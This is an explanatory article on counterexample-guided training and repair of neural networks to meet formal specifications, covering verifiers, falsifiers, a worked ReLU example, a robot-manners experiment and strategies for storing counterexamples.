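# Counterexample-guided training of neural predictors to satisfy formal specifications

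## What counterexample-guided training is

Counterexample-guided training is a method for producing a neural network that satisfies a written rule on every input in a stated range. A developer trains the network on ordinary data, then runs a search program to find inputs at which the network breaks the rule. The developer adds these inputs to the training data and trains again. The cycle ends when a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, proves that no input in the range breaks the rule. The method has several names because several fields arrived at it. Researchers mostly call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) in programming languages and control, counterexample-guided learning in machine learning, and counterexample-guided repair when they start with a finished but faulty network.

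### Why a good test score does not enforce a rule

Machine learning ordinarily judges a network by its average error on test data, a finite set of inputs with known answers that were not used in training. A rule usually covers infinitely many inputs, so test data cannot check them all. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts the position of a key's record in a sorted database table. Users may look up keys that are not in the table, and no data set can list all of those keys because there are infinitely many. Even if every training example comes from a function that only rises, the trained network's output may fall somewhere between two examples.

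An early example from robotics shows that a network with low test error can still make predictions well outside the intended range. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 m of the centre, the range they considered safe for the arm, and they wanted the predictions to stay within it too. They estimated the error by leaving out one example at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. The root-mean-square error was 0.024 m and the worst single error was 0.123 m. Their verification program nevertheless found joint angles for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 m from the centre, although the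 test errors suggested that predictions were unlikely to exceed about 0.47 m.

Even a large random test set can miss rare violations. If the violating inputs fill one millionth of the input range, a test set of 100,000 inputs drawn at random misses all of them about nine times in ten. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats random sampling as insufficient when a rule must hold on a whole domain, because such a rule allows no errors, whereas ordinary learning tolerates some on the test set.

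Correcting the network's output afterwards, instead of changing the network, may well be enough for some rules, but it does not make the prediction right. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), an essay on the robot-arm paper, points out that a final step could clamp the output to the permitted range. At one input, the robot-arm network gave 0.484 m where the true position was 0.17 m. Clamping would turn this into 0.35 m, which is permitted but still wrong by 0.18 m. Wei and colleagues add three objections. Some rules, such as one that a scheduler must not leave any job waiting forever, do not translate into corrections of single outputs. The extra check also slows down a component that developers often chose for its speed, and somebody has to update the corrections whenever the network changes.

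### Properties, counterexamples and the satisfaction function

A predictor is a trained network f that maps an input x, usually a list of numbers, to an output f(x). A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs, and it holds when

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

A specification is a set of such properties, and the predictor satisfies it when all of them hold. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y.

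Suppose a network calculates taxi fares from the length of the trip and the hour of the day, and the taxi company requires that every trip of up to 50 km, at any hour, cost between 3 and 200 euros. X is then the rectangle of inputs with a distance from 0 to 50 and an hour from 0 to 24, and Y is the interval from 3 to 200. If the network's fare for a 0.7 km trip at four in the morning is 2.40 euros, the pair (0.7, 4) is a counterexample. The rule "a longer trip never costs less" doesn't fit this form because it compares the outputs at two inputs, so it needs a somewhat wider definition.

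For a search program it is useful to know by how much an output breaks the rule. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define for this purpose a satisfaction function, a number s(y) that is zero or more exactly when the output y lies in Y. For the taxi fares one can take

s(y) = min(y − 3, 200 − y).

A fare of 15 euros gives 12, and the fare of 2.40 gives −0.60. Checking a property now means minimising s(f(x)) over all x in X. The property holds if and only if the minimum is not negative. If it is negative, the input that attains it is the most-violating counterexample. The satisfaction function is not unique, since the product (y − 3)(200 − y) also has the right sign everywhere. The choice of function can change which input counts as most violating.

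### Verifiers and falsifiers

Two kinds of program attempt this minimisation. The first, a falsifier, runs a fast local search. The standard technique is projected gradient descent, which starts at an input in X, takes a small step in the direction that lowers s(f(x)) fastest, moves back into X if the step has left it, and repeats. If s(f(x)) drops below zero, the falsifier has found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. If it stays above zero, a counterexample may still exist, because the search may have stopped at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that a failed attack provides "no mathematical guarantee that the region is safe". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes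 a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding. Every property in the benchmark is false, so a program that reports one as true probably has a bug.

A verifier checks whole sets of inputs at once. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN encloses each operation of the network between two linear functions, then combines these into one linear function that lies below the quantity being checked everywhere on a box of inputs. The minimum of a linear function on a box is easy to compute. If it is positive, the property holds on the entire box; if not, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, where the enclosure is tighter. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time for example, "unknown".

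According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. A verifier that is both always reaches the right verdict. One that is sound but incomplete never approves a faulty network but may fail to approve a good one, and *FAME* (2026) traces this "don't know" state to bounds that are too loose. For example, if the taxi network's lowest fare is 3.10 euros but the verifier can only show that no fare falls below 2.80, the property is true but the proof fails.

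Boetius and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" differently, to describe the search for counterexamples. A searcher evaluates s(f(x)) at actual inputs, and each value is an upper bound on the minimum. The searcher is sound if these bounds are valid, and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. They call a searcher that is both a verifier, and one that is sound but incomplete a falsifier. Under these definitions, projected gradient descent is sound, although it cannot prove that a specification holds. A bounding program that sometimes answers "unknown" is not a verifier, although in the usual terminology it is a sound one.

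### The loop

Counterexample-guided training starts with training data D, a specification and an empty store C, which some papers call a counterexample queue.

1. **Train.** Fit the predictor f to D and C together.
2. **Search.** For each property (X, Y), look for an input x in X with f(x) outside Y.
3. **Stop** if the verifier proves every property, and return f.
4. **Store.** Otherwise add the counterexamples to C, each with an acceptable output from Y as its answer.
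5. **Retrain.** Go back to step 1.

One pass through these steps is a round. Developers often use a falsifier to search in early rounds, when violations are common, and run the slower verifier only when the falsifier finds none. Only the verifier's result can justify stopping the loop. If the verifier returns "unknown", the loop can't stop and there is no new counterexample to store, but the developer can give the verifier more time or change the network. Systems differ in what they keep in the store and what they discard.

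The loop also has a mathematical reading, which Boetius and colleagues work out. Write θ for the weights of the network, f(x; θ) for its output with those weights, and J(θ) for whatever the developer wants to keep small: the training loss or, in repair, the distance from the original weights. For a single property the aim is to

minimise J(θ) subject to s(f(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

This is a robust optimisation problem, that is, one with a separate constraint for each of infinitely many cases. No training procedure can handle infinitely many constraints one by one. The loop therefore keeps only those at the stored counterexamples x₁, …, x_N:

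minimise J(θ) subject to s(f(xᵢ; θ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Any weights that satisfy the full rule also satisfy the N stored constraints, but weights can satisfy the stored constraints and still break the full rule, so the verifier checks for violations. Each counterexample it returns is a constraint that the current weights break, and the next round of training includes it. If no weights satisfy the stored constraints, none satisfy the full rule, and further rounds with that network are pointless. If training found the best possible weights under the stored constraints and the verifier accepted them, they would also be the best possible under the full rule. This is mostly of theoretical interest, because neural network training rarely finds the best weights. The verifier's proof is valid even when the weights are not the best, because it applies to the trained network regardless of how its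 weights were found.

Many systems follow this scheme only loosely. Wei and colleagues, for instance, add counterexamples to the training set as ordinary labelled data. A violation at a stored input then raises the loss but is not ruled out, so the network may still violate the specification there after retraining. The scheme alone also does not determine whether the loop ever reaches step 3, which is a difficult question for neural networks. Li and colleagues add that the loop typically needs specially designed starting weights and that the resulting network may be hard to verify. They favour training on bounds over whole regions, with counterexamples as a supplement.

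### Origins in program synthesis and a robot arm

The loop comes from a field that used it to correct computer programs. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), a programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes in place of its difficult constants, and a slow but obviously correct version that serves as the specification. One example isolates the rightmost 0 in a string of bits, so that 10100111 becomes 00001000. The programmer guesses that the fast solution has the form ~(x + a) & (x + b) and leaves a and b open. Here ~ flips every bit and & keeps the bits that two strings share. Suppose the first test input is x = 0, for which the right answer is 1. The pair a = 2, b = 1 passes. A second program then checks this pair against all inputs and finds that it fails at x = 1, where the sketch gives 0 and the specification gives 2.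 The input 1 is added to the stored inputs, and the next pair must be right on both. In the paper, the search arrives at a = 0 and b = 1.

In their notation, the problem is to find control bits c such that, for all inputs x, the completed sketch S(x, c) equals the specification P(x). This has the same form as the constrained problem for networks, with c in place of the weights. But here x consists of m bits, so there are only 2^m inputs. Each can appear as a counterexample at most once, so the loop must end, either with a proven program or with the finding that the sketch has no valid completion. It usually ends long before reaching that limit; the system completed a sketch of the AES encryption standard in about an hour. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) uses the name CEGIS for a generalisation of this algorithm to programs with several simultaneous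 threads. The counting argument does not carry over to a predictor on a continuous range. Although a computer stores even a taxi trip in finitely many bits, two 32-bit numbers already allow 2^64 inputs, about 18 billion billion, which is too large a limit to help in practice.

Pulina and Tacchella brought retraining on a verifier's output to neural networks, in work that the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls seminal. Their verifier replaced the curved response of each hidden neuron with a staircase of boxes that contains it. If this coarser network stays within the limits, so does the real one. However, the verifier sometimes produced spurious counterexamples, which are inputs at which the coarser network breaks the limits but the real one does not. For the original robot-arm network, the tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 m, and the desired range was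 ±0.35 m. They took one spurious counterexample, obtained the true hand position from a simulator, added the pair to the 141 training examples and retrained. The provable range shrank to ±0.4 m. Ten comparison networks, each retrained with one random input instead, reached between ±0.47 m and ±0.6 m. Adding a second example brought the range to ±0.355 m, compared with ±0.4 m to ±0.56 m for random inputs.

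This is fairly good evidence that a verifier picks more instructive inputs than random selection does, though it comes from one very small network, and Pulina and Tacchella say they lack a theoretical explanation. A fully automatic version, which used the network's own answer as the label because a simulator is not always available, reached only ±0.45 m. They also observed that retraining on a single additional example can invalidate a bound the verifier had already proven, which is why the loop has to verify again in every round. Their procedure differs from the modern loop in that only spurious counterexamples went into the training set, while a genuine one ended the run with the verdict "unsafe". They proved the final bound over infinitely many inputs, but the proven range was wider than the one they wanted.

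Adversarial training, which spread through image recognition in the following decade, still covers an infinite set of inputs but doesn't prove that the network satisfies the property on all of them. The usual property is that every picture differing from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel must receive the same label. An attack searches this neighbourhood for a picture that the network mislabels, and training continues on what the attack finds. Boetius and colleagues regard such attacks as falsifiers for robustness specifications, and they count the 2015 work of Goodfellow and colleagues among the methods that alternate between finding violations and removing them. The later formulation by Madry and colleagues (2018) includes the worst case in the loss instead of imposing it as a constraint, so training can trade it off against everything else the loss measures. In either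 form, many violations can remain after training even when none are known.

Current work on control systems proves properties over infinite input sets. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a learner that fits a network to finitely many sampled states and a verifier that checks the result over the entire continuous domain. Abate remarks that this exchange between an imprecise learner and a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many different problems. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) pairs the learner with a sound and complete verifier that divides the domain into regions so that the network is linear on each one. In the paper's introductory example, a network with eight neurons produces sixteen regions, ten of which contain violations, and the verifier returns counterexamples for all ten to the learner.

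## One round of correction: a network that rates a robot's manners

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, apply the loop to a network that scores how appropriate a household robot's actions are. They explain the method on a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, one output and two hidden nodes:

N(x) = −max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7) + 2.

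Each hidden node computes a linear function of x and then applies a ReLU, max(0, ·), which replaces a negative result with zero. The property is that N(x) ≤ 0 whenever x ≤ 0.

### The network and the property as one set of constraints

To find out whether any input breaks the property, Zavatteri and colleagues write down a list of conditions on several unknown numbers and let a solver look for values that meet all of them. Each hidden node contributes two unknowns, its value before the ReLU (a) and its value after it (h):

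a₁ = 2x + 8

h₁ = max(0, a₁)

a₂ = −3x − 7

h₂ = max(0, a₂)

y = 2 − h₁ + 5h₂

Once x is fixed, these equations determine everything else, and y equals N(x). The list also includes the negation of the property, which is the condition for a counterexample:

x ≤ 0 and y > 0.

Any solution of the whole list is therefore a counterexample, and if the list has no solution, the property holds for every x ≤ 0. Here the solver can return x = −3, which gives a₁ = −6 + 8 = 2 and a₂ = 9 − 7 = 2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and y = 2 − 2 + 10 = 10.

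The solver works with linear conditions, and max is not linear. The encoding therefore replaces h = max(0, a) with three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and either h = 0 or h = a. The "either … or" splits the problem into cases, which for this network are easy to go through by hand:

- For x ≤ −4, the first node gives zero and N(x) = −15x − 33, which is positive throughout.
- For x between −4 and −7/3, both nodes are active and N(x) = −17x − 41, which is positive below about −2.41.
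- For x between −7/3 and 0, the second node gives zero and N(x) = −2x − 6, which is negative throughout.

The two nodes are never both zero, so the network violates the property at every x below about −2.41, and −3 is just one of the solutions. No counterexample is the worst one, because N(x) grows without limit as x falls. With n hidden nodes there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Solvers rule out many of them at once, but in a later summary Zavatteri and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

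### Choosing an answer for the counterexample

Training needs an input and the answer the network should give for it. The solver has shown that 10 is wrong at x = −3, but it does not supply a right answer. In program synthesis, the slow reference program supplies one, and Pulina and Tacchella could get one from a simulator of the robot arm. Zavatteri and colleagues have only the data and the property, which 0, −1 and −1,000 all satisfy.

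They keep the input and choose the permitted output closest to the one the network gave. If s is the change in the output, the task is to

minimise s² subject to 10 + s ≤ 0.

The solution is s = −10, so the new training pair is (−3, 0). The problem has a squared objective and linear constraints, so it is a quadratic program and standard software can solve it. Making the smallest change is meant to keep the corrected pair close to the pattern in the original data. This assumes that the network's output was roughly sensible apart from the violation, which is a fair guess near the training data but a weaker one far from it. The new label is also at the edge of what the property permits, so a retrained network that outputs 0.01 at x = −3 has learned the pair almost perfectly but still violates the property. Developers can avoid the labelling problem by using a loss that penalises the violation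 itself.

One extra pair has little influence among thousands, so Zavatteri and colleagues also sample points around it and keep those whose output is permitted. In the small example, they could add (−3.1, −0.2) but would reject (−2.9, 0.1). Checking a sampled point takes much less computation than finding another counterexample and solving another quadratic program. They then retrain on the enlarged data and build new constraints from the new weights. The next counterexample may be far from the first. At x = −100, for instance, the original network gives 1,467, and a few points near −3 may do little to correct that.

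### The robot experiment

The data come from MANNERS-DB, which Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes presented in *Mind Your Manners!* (2022). They generated 1,000 simulated living-room scenes with varying numbers of people, children and animals. For each scene they collected about 15 ratings from crowd workers, who judged possible robot actions on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Zavatteri and colleagues use 11,050 input–output pairs from this dataset. Each pair has 28 inputs that describe the scene, such as the distance to the closest child and whether music is playing. Its eight outputs are scores for actions such as vacuuming, mopping the floor and carrying drinks. All values are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

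They test two properties, one at a time:

- **P1:** if the closest child is within 0.6 m, no action may score lower than mopping the floor.
- **P2:** mopping with a person within 0.6 m may never score higher than mopping with an animal within 0.6 m.

For P1, the smallest change can alter scores other than the one for mopping. Suppose the network gives mopping 0.6, carrying big objects 0.4 and every other action more than 0.6. Lowering mopping to 0.4 is a squared change of 0.2² = 0.04. Moving both scores to 0.5 reduces the total squared change to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the quadratic program returns that solution, and the new training pair has a higher appropriateness score for carrying big objects than the network gave. P2 compares two scenes, so its constraints contain two copies of the network. Each counterexample is a pair of scenes, and the correction yields two training pairs.

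The five network shapes were 6 hidden layers of 9 nodes, 7 of 8, 8 of 7, 9 of 6 and 10 of 10. Zavatteri and colleagues combined each shape with each of the two properties and three learning rates (the step size in training), for 30 runs. They trained on 8,840 of the pairs and kept 1,105 for choosing between versions of a network and 1,105 for the final test. In each round, the solver returned up to 50 counterexamples. The researchers corrected each counterexample and sampled 20 points around it, then trained a new network from random starting weights.

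All 30 runs ended with a network for which the solver had proved the property. This agrees with the authors' argument from learning theory that the loop ends with high probability, although they report only one run per combination. The table gives the number of rounds, the time and the test loss, which is mean squared error. Three of the P2 runs were far slower than the rest and have their own rows.

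| Runs | Rounds | Time | Loss before | Loss after | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, all 15 | 16–65 | 14 min – 2 h 28 min | 0.059–0.066 | 0.061–0.067 | 4,763–20,826 |
| P2, 12 fastest | 2–11 | 43 s – 13 min | 0.059–0.063 | 0.066–0.078 | 14–9,948 |
| P2, 10 layers of 10 | 62 | 2 h 36 min | 0.062 | 0.105 | 29,342 |
| P2, 7 layers of 8 | 97 | 6 h 39 min | 0.060 | 0.113 | 97,192 |
| P2, 6 layers of 9 | 136 | 14 h 16 min | 0.060 | 0.161 | 118,480 |

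P1 always took at least 16 rounds, probably in part because many of the relevant ratings violate it. Only about 2% of the pairs involve a child that close, but three quarters of those have ratings that violate the property, and these pairs stay in the training data alongside the corrected ones. In the slowest P2 run, the added pairs eventually outnumbered the original training pairs by 13 to 1, so the network's worse fit to the original ratings is unsurprising.

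### What the networks still knew afterwards

Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that certifying P1 has little impact on the loss. But the losses could also mean that many of the networks had stopped responding to the scene and gave nearly the same eight scores every time. Their loss would then be the variance of the ratings, which would explain why 17 of the 30 runs, covering all five shapes and both properties, ended with a loss of 0.066 or 0.067. Such close agreement would be odd if these networks had learned different things about the scenes.

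The ratings are noisy enough for this to be plausible. Zavatteri and colleagues describe the scores as averages over several raters, but 11,050 pairs are too many for averages over 1,000 scenes. Tjomsland and colleagues count 9,584 individual labelled samples for 650 scenes, so the pairs are most likely single ratings. Individual raters agreed poorly. The agreement figures, averaged over the 16 actions in the original collection, imply that only about 15% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between scenes. If constant scores give a loss of 0.066, even a perfect predictor would only reduce it to about 0.056. Even the small rise from 0.060 to 0.066 could therefore mean that the network had lost everything it had learned about the scenes.

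P2 pushes networks in this direction. If two scenes each have both a person and an animal within 0.6 m, P2 applies to them in either order, so neither mopping score may exceed the other and the two must be equal. A certified network must therefore give the same mopping score to every such scene, however many people are present and wherever they stand. A network that ignores its inputs satisfies P2 automatically. All five P2 runs at the highest learning rate ended with a loss of exactly 0.066. In one of them, a single correction with 14 new pairs was enough. Fourteen pairs among almost 9,000 can hardly have changed much, so the success probably came from the new random starting weights.

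The proofs are valid either way, since a network with constant scores satisfies P2, and also satisfies P1 if mopping has the lowest score. Comparing the certified networks with a constant predictor would show how much they retained of what they had learned, but the paper does not include that comparison.

### The size of the networks

The networks had between 54 and 100 hidden nodes, whereas Tjomsland and colleagues used 800 on the same collection. Zavatteri and colleagues call their networks "fairly small" and explain that they wanted to keep the computation manageable while testing whether the approach works. The experiment shows that the loop can run to completion on noisy human ratings with 28 inputs. It is weak evidence about larger networks, which have more capacity to obey a rule in one part of the input range without changing their behaviour elsewhere, but are also harder to verify.

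The timings show a hint of the second difficulty. Training took more than 90% of the time in 29 of the 30 runs. In the remaining one, a P1 run with 10 layers of 10 nodes, the solver took 5,772 of the 8,863 seconds. In the other two P1 runs with that shape, it took less than 40 seconds each. Zavatteri and colleagues nevertheless regard the number of rounds as the most important factor in running time at present, because every round repeats all the other steps. They suggest penalising violations during training so that each new network starts closer to satisfying the property.

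*Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a follow-up master's thesis by Muraro from 2024–25, applied the same correction step to larger networks on an easier problem. Its 40 networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another, and each has 248 hidden nodes but only three inputs. In each round, Muraro trained the current weights for one pass over the data instead of starting afresh. One property requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. All 40 networks came to satisfy it, after 11 rounds on average. The accuracy of their advice fell by about 0.9 percentage points on average and stayed above 93% for every network. The property covers only a tiny part of the input range, which probably makes it easier to correct the network there without changing its advice elsewhere.

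## How counterexamples are stored and reused

Retraining a network to correct its output at one input also changes its outputs at other inputs, because they all depend on the same weights. A new correction can therefore undo an earlier one. Zavatteri and colleagues kept every corrected pair, which greatly enlarged their training set in the slowest runs. A developer who wants to store fewer counterexamples needs to know which ones are safe to discard.

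### Why old counterexamples have to stay

A made-up predictor with two parameters shows what can happen without a store. Let

f(x) = a + bx,

with a = b = 0 at the start, and let the specification consist of two rules, f(1) ≥ 1 and f(0.5) ≤ 0. The developer corrects only the latest violation, each time with the smallest change to (a, b) that repairs it.

At the start f(1) = 0, which breaks the first rule. The smallest repair adds 0.5 to both parameters. Now f(1) = 1, but f(0.5) = 0.75, which breaks the second rule. The smallest repair for the second rule changes the parameters to (−0.1, 0.2). This makes f(0.5) = 0 but lowers f(1) to 0.1, which breaks the first rule again.

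| Corrections so far | a | b | f(1), at least 1 required | f(0.5), at most 0 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.675 |
| 4 | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.651 | 1.303 | 0.651 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.995 | 1.990 | 0.995 | 0 |

Each pair of corrections reduces the shortfall at x = 1 by 10%, so the shortfall never reaches zero. If the developer instead stores both points and fits them at the same time, a single step satisfies both rules, and the smallest such change is a = −1, b = 2.

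The corrections interfere because they move the parameters in similar directions. Repairing f(1) changes a and b equally, while repairing f(0.5) changes a twice as much as b. These directions are only about 18° apart, and each pair of corrections leaves 90% of the shortfall, which is the squared cosine of that angle. With rules at x = 1 and x = 0.9, the angle would be 3° and each pair of corrections would remove only 0.3% of the shortfall. With rules at x = 1 and x = −1, the directions would be at right angles, so neither correction would disturb the other and the developer could safely forget the first point.

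Adding a margin to each correction also stops the endless cycle. If the developer corrects f(1) to 1.1 instead of 1, and f(0.5) to −0.1 instead of 0, both rules hold after 45 corrections, which is still much more work than one joint fit.

### Forgetting in neural networks

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain a few hidden errors for testing verifiers. Each network had to misclassify one chosen input near each of ten data points but classify the surrounding inputs correctly. To get the surrounding inputs right, they used adversarial training, in which an attack found a new perturbation, or small change, of each data point in every epoch (one pass through the data). Training on only the newest perturbations had difficulty converging, because learning a new one often made the network misclassify ones from earlier epochs.

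Their remedy, a "perturbation sliding window", kept each data point's perturbations from the latest w epochs and averaged the training loss over them. They tested four window sizes on one type of network, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the average number of hidden errors, out of ten, that strong attacks failed to find after training.

| Largest perturbation | Numbers per input | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 | w = 300 |
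|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

A window of one is ordinary adversarial training, and a window of ten was no better, so a store can be too small to help. The scores count the hidden errors that remained, which only indirectly measures how well the networks satisfied a rule elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues also created an unusually sharp conflict by requiring wrong answers right beside correct ones, so a network with an ordinary specification may well need a shorter window.

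The window added little computation. The attack could take up to 150 steps from each of 150 starting points, or 22,500 steps per data point in each epoch. Training on 300 stored perturbations adds just over 1% to that.

Keeping the old counterexamples does not always prevent forgetting. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find cars in artificial road pictures. Their generator placed up to three cars on a background, so they always knew the correct labels. They counted a picture as a counterexample if precision (the share of the network's detections that were correct) or recall (the share of cars it found) was below 0.75. In each cycle, they added half of the new counterexamples to the training pictures and set the other half aside for testing. They tried adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original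 1,500 training pictures, and continued with the best resulting network.

The table shows average precision on the counterexamples set aside in each cycle. Every value is an average over five experiments.

| Network | Cycle 1 counterexamples | Cycle 2 counterexamples | Cycle 3 counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | – | – |
| After cycle 1, 17% added | 0.82 | 0.59 | – |
| After cycle 2, 50% added | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
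| After cycle 3, 8% added | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| After cycle 3, 17% added | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| After cycle 3, 35% added | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| After cycle 3, 50% added | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All four networks from the third cycle did worse on the first cycle's counterexamples than the network before them, although half of those counterexamples were still in the training set. In three of the four, precision on them was nearly back to its original level. Precision on ordinary test pictures stayed above 0.98 throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. Here the stored counterexamples only contributed to an average loss, whereas in the two-parameter example both stored points were strict requirements.

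New counterexamples also became harder to find. The first cycle took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the longer searches as informal evidence that the network had improved. The longer searches also mean that stored counterexamples would take more time to replace.

### A counterexample queue in pseudocode

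The store of counterexamples has no standard name. Dreossi and colleagues call theirs an "augmentation set", and Wei and colleagues simply enlarge the training data. The descriptive label "counterexample queue" suits a store that removes its oldest entries first, but it is not an established term. The procedure below combines the main design choices, which are marked in square brackets.

```
queue = empty list, oldest entry first

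repeat
    repeat up to R times
        train f on batches of B inputs:
            (1 - p) * B from the ordinary data
            p * B from the queue            [SHARE, ORDER]
    until f obeys the rules at all stored inputs   [CHEAP TEST]

    found = violations from a fast search   [ENTRY]
    if found is empty
        run the verifier
        if it proves every property, return f
        if it answers "unknown", stop without a result
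        found = counterexamples from the verifier

    for each x in found, and m neighbours of each x   [ENTRY]
        if no stored input is within distance d       [DUPLICATES]
            add it to the queue with an acceptable output

    while the queue has more than N entries    [SIZE LIMIT]
        remove the oldest                      [EVICTION]
```

With p = 0 and N = 0, the developer never trains on counterexamples. With N = 1 and no ordinary data, the procedure resembles the endless cycle in the two-parameter example. The limit R is necessary because a network may be unable to satisfy all the stored rules, or training may fail to find weights that satisfy them.

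### What enters the queue

A verifier that stops at the first violation returns a counterexample quickly, but that counterexample may not be useful. If the second rule in the made-up example requires f(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 0.5, then the function after the first correction, f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x, breaks the rule everywhere in that range, and the verifier could return x = 0.1. The smallest change that satisfies f(1) ≥ 1 and f(0.1) ≤ 0 still gives f(0.5) = 0.44, so the loop has to continue. Storing the worst violation, at x = 0.5, instead leads directly to f(x) = 2x − 1, which satisfies the rule on the whole range.

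Finding the worst point takes a lot of computation because the verifier must show that no other input is worse. Boetius and colleagues note that verifiers able to do this have theoretical advantages but are not widely available, and they modified an existing verifier for their experiments. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues' attack runs a local search for the worst violation near a given input, which takes less computation.

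Another option is to store several counterexamples per round. This requires additional searches but reduces the number of training rounds if the points lie in different parts of the input range. A solver may return almost the same point repeatedly, so randomising its choices can help. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening did this in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) to make their counterexamples more varied.

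Neighbours of a counterexample take little computation to generate but quickly enlarge the training set. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, trained networks to judge the stability of power grids. In one of their two applications, they added 99 neighbouring samples with every counterexample, and the training set grew from 5 million samples to nearly 14 million. Based on their settings, new grid layouts account for about 2.4 million of the added samples, so counterexamples and their neighbours must make up most of the remaining 6 million or so. In the other application, they added only five neighbours per counterexample. They did not test how many neighbours are worthwhile.

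Dreossi and colleagues did the opposite and required stored counterexamples to be at least 0.5 apart. Their distance between two pictures counts differences in background and car models, then adds the numerical differences in features such as brightness and car position. This rule raised the average time to generate a counterexample from 30 to 55 seconds, with no clear benefit over plain random sampling. After retraining, precision improved slightly more (15.0 percentage points instead of 14.4) and recall slightly less (14.3 instead of 14.6).

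Removing exact duplicates takes less computation, and it affects training as well as memory, because an input stored twice counts twice in the loss. The extra weight may be useful if the network has failed to learn that input, but accidental duplicates get it too. A developer who wants to emphasise a counterexample that the network keeps getting wrong can remove duplicates and raise that counterexample's weight.

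### How often the network trains on stored inputs

If training draws at random from one combined data set, the queue's share of each batch depends on the queue's size. In Zavatteri and colleagues' robot experiment, the added pairs made up from 0.2% to 93% of the final training data. Reserving a fixed share p of each batch for stored inputs avoids both extremes. With batches of 256 inputs and p = 1/4, for example, every batch contains 64 stored inputs. If the queue has ten entries, each appears about six times per batch, and the network may learn those ten answers without learning to follow the rule on nearby inputs. If the queue has 100,000 entries, each appears about once every 1,560 batches. In both cases, ordinary data makes up three quarters of each batch instead of all of it.

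Dreossi and colleagues' results show no single best share of counterexamples to add and no simple trend between the amount added and precision. Adding 17% gave the highest precision on all three sets of counterexamples in the third cycle, but 50% was clearly better than 17% in the second.

The order in which counterexamples are drawn from the queue matters when the network can't train on all of them at once. Drawing at random requires no extra computation. Favoring the inputs with the worst violations directs training to where the network is failing, but the developer must first compute the network's current output at every stored input. Always choosing the newest takes little computation but risks undoing earlier corrections. Zhou and colleagues train on their entire window in every epoch, which is feasible with 20 data points per network.

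### Size limits and eviction

Training time is more of a concern than memory as the dataset grows, since each addition makes a full pass over the data take longer. Memory is rarely the reason for a size limit. The 118,480 pairs that Zavatteri and colleagues added in their slowest run consist of 36 numbers each and would fit into about 17 megabytes.

Stored counterexamples may also be mislabeled. Polgreen and colleagues used a neural network to write loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. The network reads examples of program states labeled "true" or "false" and proposes a formula that fits them. Its weights stay fixed throughout this process, and the stored counterexamples are part of its input. Sometimes the verifier finds that the formula is true at a state x but false at the program's next state x′. Making the formula false at x or true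 at x′ would repair it, but the counterexample does not determine which is right. Polgreen and colleagues label x as false, which may be a mistake, and several such mistakes can rule out every correct invariant.

For this reason, Polgreen and colleagues keep a limited number of counterexamples and discard older ones as new ones arrive, so wrong answers eventually disappear. The complete method solved 21 benchmark problems, compared with 12 for the same network without counterexamples. This shows that the loop helped, but it is unclear whether the limit did, because they neither report the size of the store nor compare it with an unlimited one.

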